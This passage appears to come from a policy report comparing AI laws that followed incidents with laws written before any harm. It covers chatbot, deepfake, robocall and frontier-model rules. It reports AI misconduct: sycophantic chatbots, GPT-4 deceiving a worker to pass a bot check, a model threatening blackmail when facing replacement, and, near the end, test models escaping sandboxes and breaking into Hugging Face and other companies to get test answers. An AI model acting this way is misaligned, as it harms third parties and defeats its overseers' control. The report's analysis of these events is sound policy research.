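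Other parts go much further, requiring operators to assess the risks of a new or substantially modified companion chatbot before releasing it, according to the Office of Senator Padilla's *A Victory for Children*. In the July 2026 version, the assessment had to cover foreseeable physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious invasions of privacy and illegal discrimination. To do this seriously, an operator has to look for harms that nobody has yet suffered. The new rules also bring back the independent audits that the Assembly had removed from SB 243.

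Limits on designs that keep children talking also followed visible harms. The July version barred "excessively sycophantic" replies, which flatter or agree with a child enough to undermine the child's judgment. The committee relied on an experiment as well as lawsuits for this ban. Stanford researchers found that AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49 percent more often than people did, and that a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made participants less willing to repair a quarrel. The July version also set default limits of one hour per conversation and two hours a day, which only a parent could change.

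This law is mixed under the coding scheme, although its name makes it look like a reaction to one death. Its crisis rules are reactive, but the duty to assess risks before release covers both past and future harms. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, one of its authors, used the death to argue for the broader approach. "What happened to Adam Raine is not an edge case; it is a warning," she said in a statement from the Office of Assemblymember Wicks (2026).

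Politics may explain the greater breadth more than the second death does. After a ballot measure, legislators could see that others might write the rules without them, and OpenAI now wanted a law. The company also sought influence over the details and may have had some. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to lobby Newsom shortly before the bill passed, and that late amendments narrowed the situations in which families could sue. It is unclear whether the lobbying and the amendments were connected.

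### How the remedy spread

Other states could model their laws on California's and New York's. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve states with companion chatbot laws by mid-2026, although it names only eleven, including those two. All the laws require a protocol for referring suicidal users to crisis services. Georgia and Washington extended the protocol to cover eating disorders, and Connecticut and Rhode Island extended it to cover threats to other people. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* describes the Oregon and Washington laws as following California's framework of disclosures and safety protocols.

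Once one state enacts a remedy, another can adopt it without any new incident. The first incident can therefore influence many laws, including some whose sponsors never mention it.

New York passed a second, much broader law in October 2026. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that it prohibits a dozen kinds of "unsafe" features when companion chatbots talk to children, including flattery, encouraging secrecy and claiming to have emotions. An analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that states were moving from requiring disclosures and crisis protocols to regulating how chatbots work, but that several of New York's categories were broadly worded or undefined.

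Gonzalez had introduced a similar bill in early 2026. The New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee* links the bill to current research and to the news that Character.AI and Google had just settled several families' lawsuits. Researchers had warned about addictive AI companions in August 2024, but rules on them became law in the two states only in the autumn of 2026.

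### What the chatbot companies changed

Companies moved faster than legislatures. Character.AI announced pop-up referrals to a suicide hotline in the same week as the Florida lawsuit. In November 2025 it stopped letting people under 18 have open-ended conversations with its chatbots, which neither New York's law nor SB 243 required. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raines sued.

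*OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary, 2026) lists the changes OpenAI made next. The company added software that estimates whether a user is a minor. It also wrote rules that forbid ChatGPT, in conversations with minors, from engaging romantically, encouraging emotional dependence or claiming to be human. In August 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version with protections that young users can't switch off.

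These changes give some support to the claim that safety rules follow incidents. OpenAI introduced parental controls more than a year after it warned about emotional bonds, and only after a death and a lawsuit. The company could already have been working on them, but the lawsuit is the simpler explanation for the timing. A lawsuit immediately threatens a company with damages and lost customers, while a bill may take a year to pass or never pass.

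Voluntary safeguards can also influence later laws. OpenAI endorsed SB 1119 after adopting several of the protections the bill requires, and O'Leary praises the bill for allowing ChatGPT's memory feature. The July version would have required companies to delete children's conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to let the chatbot remember them. Rules that companies help write based on products they already sell may be workable, but they are less likely to cover harms the companies have overlooked.

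### Fake nude images

In October 2023, a student at Aledo High School in Texas used an AI app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nudes. One of the girls, 14-year-old Elliston Berry, tried for months to get the images taken off Snapchat, which removed them only after Senator Ted Cruz's office contacted the company. Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act in June 2024. President Trump signed it on May 19, 2025, about 19 months after the images appeared.

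The act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-made. It also requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The removal rule closely matches Berry's experience, but both provisions go well beyond it because they also cover adults and real photographs.

Deepfake pornography and the idea of a federal ban both predated the Aledo images. The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user who posted fake pornographic videos of actresses in 2017. Two years later, the security company Deeptrace estimated that 96 percent of deepfake videos online were pornography made without consent. Virginia and California passed laws against such material in 2019, and Representative Joseph Morelle introduced a bill on intimate deepfakes in Congress in May 2023, five months before the Aledo images. By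 the time of the Aledo case, the tools had become easy enough for a teenager to use on classmates. Two senators from different parties also now had victims who were willing to speak publicly.

Platforms had a year to set up their removal systems, so the 48-hour rule was not yet in force in late December 2025, when users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Grok complied on a very large scale, sometimes with pictures of children, and posted the results publicly. On January 9, 2026, X limited Grok's image tools on the site to paying subscribers. Several days later, after further criticism, X said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

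Regulators mostly used powers they already had. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act on January 12, and the European Commission opened one under the Digital Services Act two weeks later. British ministers also said they would bring into force an offence of creating such images. Parliament had already passed the offence in 2025, so the scandal affected only when it would take effect.

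The European Union's response went further. In November 2025, the Commission had proposed amendments to simplify and delay parts of the AI Act, but they didn't include a ban on AI tools for making fake nudes. After the Grok scandal, the European Parliament and the member states' governments each added one, and negotiators agreed on a ban in May 2026. As in New York, lawmakers added to an existing bill after an incident, even though this bill was originally meant to reduce the burden of regulation. The ban applies to other companies' tools as well as Grok. But fake nudes were already a well-documented problem when EU lawmakers negotiated the original AI Act in 2023, and they required only that deepfakes be labeled.

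### A fake presidential voice

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got automated phone calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. On February 8, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which generally prohibits automated calls with artificial voices unless the recipient has consented.

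The FCC could act within 18 days because it only had to interpret a law more than 30 years old. In November 2023 it had also opened an inquiry into AI and unwanted calls, so its staff were already studying the question. The robocall probably determined the timing of the ruling but had much less effect on its content.

The ruling covers far more than elections. It also applies to a fraudster who imitates a grandchild's voice and asks for bail money, a scam that authorities had been warning about for some time. It does not cover a fake video of Biden on social media, which might reach more voters, because the ruling is based on the 1991 law, which is about telephones.

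### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority acted even faster after a visible failure. On March 20, 2023, a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. On March 30, the authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy.

The authority mentioned the leak when it announced the order, but none of the order's grounds is about the leak. The grounds are that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, that it had no adequate legal basis for collecting the data to train its models, that ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about people, and that the service did not check users' ages. All four problems had existed since ChatGPT's release and did not depend on the bug. The leak may have prompted the authority to look, or to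 look sooner, though the order itself refers only to media coverage of ChatGPT in general.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation had been in force since 2018 and allowed the authority to impose an urgent temporary ban. The regulation also determined which changes OpenAI made to ChatGPT, which returned on April 28 with clearer privacy information, a form for objecting to the use of one's data in training, and a question about the user's age.

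In February 2023, a year before Setzer's death, the same authority issued an order blocking the companion chatbot Replika, citing the risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people and the lack of any effective age check. It could act without waiting for a death because European law already protected children's data. American states had no comparable rule for AI companions and had to pass new laws.

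| Rule | Starting event | Rule adopted | Delay | What existed before the event | Reach beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York budget law | Florida lawsuit, October 2024 | May 2025 | 7 months | Bill on wrong information from chatbots | Small: adults too |
| California SB 243 | Florida lawsuit, October 2024 | October 2025 | 12 months | Researchers' warnings | Small: adults too |
| California SB 1119 | Raine lawsuit, August 2025 | September 2026 | 12 months | AB 1064 and early drafts of SB 243 | Large: risk assessment before release |
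| TAKE IT DOWN Act | School images, October 2023 | May 2025 | 19 months | State laws and a bill in Congress | Moderate: adults, real photographs |
| EU ban on fake-nude tools | Grok images, December 2025 | Agreed May 2026 | 4 to 5 months | Amendments to the AI Act without a ban | Moderate: all such tools |
| FCC ruling | Robocall, January 21, 2024 | February 8, 2024 | 18 days | 1991 law and an open inquiry | Moderate: all AI-voiced robocalls |
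| Italy's order | Data leak, March 20, 2023 | March 30, 2023 | 10 days | EU data protection law | Large: grounds unrelated to the leak |

As with the first responses to ChatGPT, the fastest rules applied existing law. The delays for the other rules reflect legislative calendars as much as how seriously politicians took the harm. These delays would be longer if counted from the first warnings, at about eight years for fake nudes.

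### Should known harms come first?

Supporters of such laws can argue that governments owe most to people whom AI has demonstrably hurt. A legislature that knows how a child died can also write a more precise rule than one that has to imagine the danger. Stanford HAI says that the most serious risks of advanced AI often don't emerge until after release, however carefully the developer tests the system. If so, a government that ignored past incidents would lose much of its best information.

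Political conditions also favor this priority. On the panel that Bracy describes, Gill Whitehead of Oxford University said society has a "very low tolerance for harm to children" and predicted that more incidents would lead to more regulation.

It is less clear that the priority comes at the expense of future risks. California enacted SB 243 and SB 53 in the same autumn. In December 2025, New York parents, some of whom had lost children to what they called the harms of AI chatbots and social media, wrote to Governor Kathy Hochul in support of the RAISE Act, a state bill on the most powerful models. In their letter, published by Tech Oversight (2025), they argue that the fight over basic safety standards matters for children and families. These parents had the strongest claim to attention for a known harm, and they used it to support a law about harms that had not occurred. This is only one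 letter, and an advocacy group had an interest in publicizing it, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if attention to known harms led people to neglect future ones.

The moral argument is weaker where someone had foreseen the harm, as with addictive AI companions and fake nudes. The next victims of a foreseeable harm are real people too, even though nobody can name them yet, so a duty to protect real people supports acting on credible warnings as well as responding to deaths.

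Lawmakers also risk preparing for the last case within a single category of harm. The requirement to refer suicidal users to crisis services spread from New York and California to every state on MultiState's list. But in its defense against the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had urged their son to seek help more than 100 times. If that is right, ChatGPT was already doing the most concrete thing that New York's law requires, and it wasn't enough. SB 243 also requires a protocol to prevent chatbots from producing content about suicide, and Adam's Law adds alerts to parents.

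No one yet knows how well any of these measures work. Andrew Strait of the UK's AI Security Institute told the same panel that cause and effect are hard to prove for private conversations with a chatbot. Strait wanted to know how often children ask chatbots about self-harm, how the systems respond and how users adapt. Without that information, he said, "we will be left with horrible cases," and people will argue afterward about whether anyone could have prevented them. SB 243 will provide a little of this information by requiring operators to report how many crisis referrals they make each year. The first reports are due after July 1, 2027, nearly three years after the Florida lawsuit.

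## Laws written before the harm occurred

Between 2023 and 2026, the European Union, the US president, California and New York all adopted rules to prevent AI disasters that had never happened. These rules are the best evidence against the content claim, because lawmakers had no disaster to base them on. They drew instead on product releases, each other's rules and the companies they were regulating.

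### The EU's chapter on general-purpose models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set strict conditions for "high-risk" ones, such as ranking job applicants. A general-purpose model didn't fit this scheme, so its developer would have had few duties even if other companies built high-risk products on it.

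ChatGPT runs on a general-purpose AI model, and the final EU AI Act has a separate chapter for such models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) traces "general-purpose AI" as a legal concept to the Act, which defines these models by their "significant generality" and their ability to do many different tasks well.

National governments had drafted a section on general-purpose systems before ChatGPT's release, although the chapter is often described as a reaction to it. They adopted that section six days after the release, as part of their joint version of the Act. The section would have let the Commission apply some of the high-risk rules to such systems later.

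ChatGPT's popularity made the question of how to regulate general-purpose AI models much more urgent. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed duties for their developers, while France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation. Under the compromise they reached that December, all developers of these models have some duties, such as documenting how they trained them. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

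The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Outside researchers estimate that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, took about twice that many. The negotiators set the threshold just below the most famous model of the day, so they seem to have been responding to capabilities that AI had already demonstrated.

The list of risks in the Commission's Code of Practice looks more like foresight. Companies can sign the code, published in July 2025, to show they are meeting these duties. It names four systemic risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people. In early 2023, the public complained about ChatGPT mostly because of invented facts and students who cheated, and neither is on the list. Researchers and AI developers had been warning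 about weapons and loss of control. One of them, Yoshua Bengio, led the *International AI Safety Report* and chaired one of the groups that drafted the code.

ChatGPT's release helps explain why and when the EU regulated general-purpose models, but not which disasters the EU worried about. The parts on mass-casualty weapons and loss of control count as anticipatory under the coding scheme, even though the release helped get them into law.

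### A presidential order that lasted less than 15 months

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents some power over industry for national defense. The order required companies to tell the government when they were training very powerful models, how they protected those models, and what their safety tests found.

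The order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. This was ten times the EU's threshold and more than any known model had used, so the rule covered only future models. The order gave three examples of what such a model might do: make it much easier for non-experts to create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enable powerful cyberattacks; and evade human control through deception.

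President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day in office. This seems to suggest that rules written before anyone is hurt don't last, because there are no victims to defend them. Four months later Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, whose supporters included victims of fake nudes.

But the order also dealt with existing harms, such as discrimination by algorithms and AI-assisted fraud, and Trump revoked those parts on the same day, along with dozens of Biden's other orders. The order's legal form explains this better than the lack of victims does, since a president can cancel an order without asking Congress. Congress could have made the reporting duties permanent. *Governance at a Crossroads* (Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 150 AI bills from the two years before Trump took office, and none of them turned those duties into law.

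The order lasted less than 15 months, but some of its content survived. A federal institute that the Biden administration had set up to test AI models was renamed but kept looking for national security risks. California and New York also adopted the order's threshold, including the phrase "integer or floating-point operations", to help determine which models they regulate.

### California's first bill and the veto

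SB 1047, which Senator Wiener introduced in February 2024, was clearly anticipatory. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the June draft, describes the bill's targets as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

The draft defined "critical harm" in four ways:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
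- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model committing serious crimes on its own
- other harms of similar severity

It didn't say how many deaths make "mass casualties".

The bill would have required developers to write a safety plan and be able to shut a model down before they began training it. From 2028, they would also have needed a certificate from an outside auditor before releasing a model. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, and given them 72 hours to report a safety incident. The fine for a first violation could have reached 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labor. The bill covered only models that took over $100 million of computing to train, so the maximum fine would have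 been more than $10 million.

The Senate passed an earlier version of the bill by 32 votes to 1. No AI disaster had prompted this support, so a legislature can evidently back a strict rule based on warnings alone. One of the bill's sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organized the experts' statement about the risk of extinction.

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* quotes him as saying that regulation "must be based on empirical evidence and science", but his full message is more favorable to early action than this quotation suggests. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agrees with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He also accepts, at the start of the sentence about evidence, that California may need to act alone.

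Newsom objected mainly to which models the bill covered. It regulated only the largest and most expensive ones, although smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. It also ignored how people used a model, so a large one would face strict standards even for basic tasks.

These reasons don't fit well with what Newsom did next. On September 29, 2025, a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold. Its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so it leaves out even more of the smaller companies. The main difference is that SB 53 doesn't require a shutdown capability or outside audits, and doesn't ban the release of dangerous models. The cost to industry therefore seems a better explanation for the veto than the size threshold. Newsom began his veto message by praising the state's AI companies, which he said include 32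 of the world's top 50.

The veto gives some support to the neglect claim. Newsom mentions signing more than a dozen bills in the previous 30 days on "specific, known risks" of AI. But the one bill aimed at an unseen catastrophe was also far more demanding than most, so we can't tell how much its subject contributed to the veto.

### An expert report and a weaker law

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend a better approach. Its leaders were the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. The group's *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that the state collect reports of incidents, and that the law protect whistleblowers. It drew lessons from the tobacco and fossil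 fuel industries, where companies knew about dangers long before the public did.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) follows much of this advice. A large developer must publish a risk framework and follow it. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

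The bill became much weaker in the last weeks before it passed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the amendments, which dropped independent audits, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. For a company just above the new threshold, the maximum fine is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

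SB 53 uses a threshold based on a developer's size, although the experts' report advised against this because a small company can build a powerful model, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown. Three business groups accurately quoted this passage when they asked for changes to the bill, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025). According to the law's own findings, smaller developers may pose catastrophic risks in the future, and California may then need another law.

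### New York's version

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. It was closer to SB 1047, with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The bill originally defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

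Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments became law on March 27, 2026, and replaced most of the text with language from California's law. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) opens with California's claim to lead the world in AI, with the name of the state changed.

The new version lowers the threshold from 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50, so it covers smaller disasters, but it no longer bans dangerous releases. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to BillTrack50, a legislation tracker.

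New York kept a few stricter rules. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and must describe their safety practices "in detail". A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the starting date as January 1, 2027.

| Rule | Definition of catastrophe | Main duties | Time to report an incident |
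|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society; no figures | Test models, reduce risks, protect models from theft | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Serious risk to security, the economy or public health; no figures | Tell the government about training, security and test results | None set |
| SB 1047, June 2024 draft (vetoed) | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage | Shutdown capability, audits, no release at unreasonable risk | 72 hours |
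| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage | Publish and follow a risk framework, summarize risk assessments | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage | Safety plan, testing, no release at unreasonable risk | 72 hours |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Same as SB 53 | Nearly the same as SB 53 | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in danger |

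### Who wrote the threat models

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act cover the same three threats. A model might give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It might carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. It might also escape the control of its developer or user. These threats closely resemble the three examples in Biden's order, and SB 1047 had a similar list.

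Weapons and cyberattacks are also common in AI companies' risk frameworks. This doesn't prove that lawmakers copied the companies' list, because both groups drew on the same small group of researchers. The state laws' definition of catastrophe doesn't include the companies' other common threat model, the automation of AI research.

The copying of existing practice is much clearer in SB 53's duties. According to the bill's findings, major developers already publish risk frameworks voluntarily, but the law is needed because some report too little. Anthropic wrote to legislators that the bill would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many other developers already followed.

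The state laws also leave the most important details to the companies. A framework must explain which capability thresholds the company uses and what it does when a model reaches one, but the company chooses both. Suppose one developer promises to test its models for hacking skills every month, and another promises to test them only "when appropriate". If both go three months without testing, the first has broken its framework and may be fined, while the second probably hasn't, even though its models are no safer. This gives companies a reason to promise less, although a company that weakens its framework must publish a justification within 30 days.

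Lawmakers supported these threat models mainly with demonstrations. For loss of control, the committee analysis of SB 53 describes a test in which GPT-4 posed as a person with poor eyesight to get a human worker to solve a puzzle designed to block bots. In another test, an Anthropic model facing replacement indicated that it would blackmail the engineer responsible. For chemical weapons, the analysis cites a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed a drug-design system to select for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. The system generated 40,000 potential chemical weapons in six hours.

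The last example, a drug-design system, was the committee's most alarming evidence about chemical weapons, but SB 53 does not cover systems of that kind. The law applies only to general-purpose models trained with enormous computing power, and the drug-design system was small and specialized.

### Do these laws neglect present harms?

Critics say laws like these focus on speculative disasters while AI is already hurting people. In *AI Snake Oil*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimating the probability of catastrophe from highly advanced AI is not meaningful, because there is no past data to check the estimate against. Wiener disputed that the risks were speculative. "It's not science fiction at all," he told KQED about SB 1047, arguing that people were already trying to shut down power grids and build chemical weapons, and that AI could make this easier.

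Critics point to real gaps in these rules. CalMatters (2025) notes that SB 53 doesn't apply when a government uses AI to score people and then denies them services or accuses them of fraud. Abiri (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Media*, objects that the EU's Act and Biden's order concentrate on measurable risks and so overlook how AI affects public debate and trust in the media. Abiri calls this approach "reactive", though many of the risks it targets had not yet caused harm.

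But California's chatbot laws, and the many other AI bills Newsom signed in the year of the veto, suggest that concern about catastrophic risks is not keeping the state from addressing present harms.

Europe is a better example for the critics. The duties on general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August 2025, and three months later the Commission proposed to delay the rules on high-risk uses such as hiring. People treated unfairly by a hiring algorithm could therefore wait longer for protection than the possible victims of an AI-designed weapon. But the proposed delay probably had little to do with fear of catastrophe, since the technical standards for high-risk systems were late and businesses had complained about the cost.

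Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest against expensive duties, since a government with no data can't tell whether they are worth the expense. It is weaker against SB 53, which mostly requires companies to provide information. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* argues that a lack of evidence is a reason to pass such laws, because a government that waits for proof before requiring transparency may never get it. The paper also warns against trusting a good safety record too much, noting that the space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before the launch that destroyed it.

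### Is disclosure enough?

Other critics argue, with good reason, that the state laws do too little about future disasters. Neither state sets a minimum standard of safety, so a company could publish a weak framework and follow it without breaking the law. In May 2026 a New York legislator proposed requiring the state's new office to set minimum standards by July 2028. SB 53 also doesn't require developers to be able to switch off a model. A July 2025 draft required them only to disclose whether they could, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

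The reporting rules in both SB 53 and the EU's Act also have three gaps, according to work by Gomez and others that Schwab and colleagues describe. Neither law requires companies to report near misses, adds up related incidents that are individually too small to count, or treats an incident as more urgent because its harm would be irreversible.

SB 1047 would have at least partly filled the first two gaps. Suppose an AI agent carries out ten linked cyberattacks on power companies, each doing $150 million of damage, for a total of $1.5 billion. SB 53 counts only damage from "a single incident", so a company could argue that none of the ten attacks qualifies. The June 2024 draft of SB 1047 counted related attacks together and had a lower threshold, so the attacks would have qualified as a critical harm by the fourth one.

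Suppose a model breaks out of a test and copies itself to an outside server, but its developer deletes the copy before anyone gets hurt. SB 1047 would have required the developer to report the escape if it had demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. SB 53 would not require a report, unless perhaps the model had deceived the developer to get around its controls.

Californians also can't obtain incident reports through public records requests. From January 2027 the state will publish yearly summaries, which should show roughly how many incidents there are but won't name the companies whose models caused them.

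Even so, these laws do anticipate harm. They require companies to say in advance what they would do about a dangerous model, and they cover unreleased models that a company uses internally. A company that breaks its own promises can be fined before anyone is hurt. Stronger duties are also rare elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of 20 jurisdictions outside the United States and China as of July 2026 and found that only the EU had a binding requirement for developers to evaluate their models.

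### AI-designed biology

The drug-design experiment was one of several warnings about specialized AI models in chemistry and biology. Some of these models predict what comes next in a DNA or protein sequence, much as a chatbot does with text. Scientists use them to design medicines and study disease, but someone might use one to make a virus or toxin more dangerous.

In September 2025, researchers in California reported that they had used such models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 worked. These viruses can't infect people. The next month, Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign the genes for known toxins so that they often got past the software that DNA suppliers use to spot dangerous orders. The software's makers improved it, but it still missed about 3 percent of the designs most likely to work.

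One binding rule, in Biden's order, dealt directly with models trained mainly on biological sequences. It set their threshold at 10^23 calculations, a thousand times lower than the order's general threshold. The Arc Institute's DNA model Evo 2 took about 2 × 10^24 calculations to train, 20 times the biological threshold, but it was released in February 2025, a month after Trump revoked the order.

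None of the later laws replaced this rule. Evo 2 used about a fiftieth of the computing power that would bring it under California's or New York's law, and it also isn't a general-purpose model. The European Commission's guidelines on the EU AI Act describe general-purpose models as ones that can generate language, images or video, which excludes a model that produces only DNA. This gap will remain when New York's law takes effect in January 2027.

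Controls on DNA suppliers could provide a second line of defense, because a design is harmless until someone makes it. Biden's order led to a rule requiring federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders. In May 2025 Trump told officials to replace the rule with a stronger version within 90 days, but they missed the deadline.

The biological gap is a poor example of the neglect claim, because no recent incident drew lawmakers' attention away from biological models. Newsom had warned about small, specialized models in his veto message, then signed a law that doesn't cover them. A better explanation is that lawmakers wrote their definitions with chatbots in mind. Biological models also come largely from universities and nonprofit institutes, which often publish them for anyone to download, so rules designed for a few rich companies would fit them badly.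 Some developers take precautions that no law requires. The Arc Institute, for example, left viruses that infect humans out of Evo 2's training data.

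## How governments and companies responded to the 2026 cyber incidents

In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model with exceptional hacking skills. A series of incidents followed, including a July breach in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. In September, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a prominent warning that AI could cause human extinction. Members of the US Congress had written several bills on advanced AI before the July breach, so we can compare what they proposed before and after it.

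### An executive order after a demonstration

On April 7, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave access to 11 partners, including Apple and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers got similar models.

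A draft executive order in May would have given the government up to 90 days with a powerful new model before the developer shared it with other partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump scrapped the draft after the industry objected, CIO Dive reported, and about two weeks later, on June 2, signed a weaker version that cut the 90 days to 30. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits the shorter period to David Sacks, who was advising Trump from outside the White House. Sacks also kept the testing voluntary when others wanted to require it.

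*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), as signed, rules out mandatory licensing of new models. The National Security Agency uses a classified test of models' hacking abilities to decide which ones qualify for early testing, so a model that could design a pathogen but couldn't hack would not qualify.

The order names no model or event, but Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* calls it clearly a response to Mythos and other powerful models. The timing is consistent with that. Trump signed it 56 days after Anthropic's announcement, whereas Biden took 334 days to sign an order after ChatGPT's release. Europe also reacted. The day before Trump signed, the European Commission confirmed that Anthropic had agreed to give it access to Mythos, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs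 AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

Like SB 53, the order is reactive or anticipatory depending on how broadly one describes the harm. Its testing rules cover only the ability that Mythos had just demonstrated, while Biden's order also covered weapons of mass destruction and models that evade human control. A demonstration can apparently narrow what a rule covers as much as an incident can.

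The government soon went beyond voluntary testing. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* reports that on June 12 the Commerce Department used an export law to shut down two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking abilities. As with Italy's order against ChatGPT, officials could act quickly because they already had a law to use, even though it was written for another purpose.

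### The Hugging Face breach and other incidents

In mid-July, Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) identified the attackers as its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be isolated, with some of their usual safeguards turned down. The models found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. About 1,000 agents took part, according to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that researchers later found agents had built their own message board.

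OpenAI's statement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems, four times at the same organization. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but an error had left an outside company's test environment connected to the internet. Two of the three organizations confirmed that they had not noticed the access, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

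Meta reported similar behavior in its own tests. *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (The Indian Express, September 2026) reported that Google's models had entered three companies' systems. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions during its tests, most of them by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute's testers had deliberately given the models internet access.

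Anthropic's earliest incidents dated from April, although these reports made the problem look like a sudden outbreak in the summer of 2026. Anthropic found them only because OpenAI's disclosure had prompted it to look. The incidents were also rare, at about one run in 23,500. As in the hospital scandal example, the number of known incidents can rise because more people are checking.

The delay also makes it harder to classify rules as reactive or anticipatory. By May, Claude models had already broken into a real company, but nobody knew. An undiscovered incident can't influence a rule, so a rule written between the break-in and its discovery still counts as anticipatory.

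### A kill switch bill drafted before the breach

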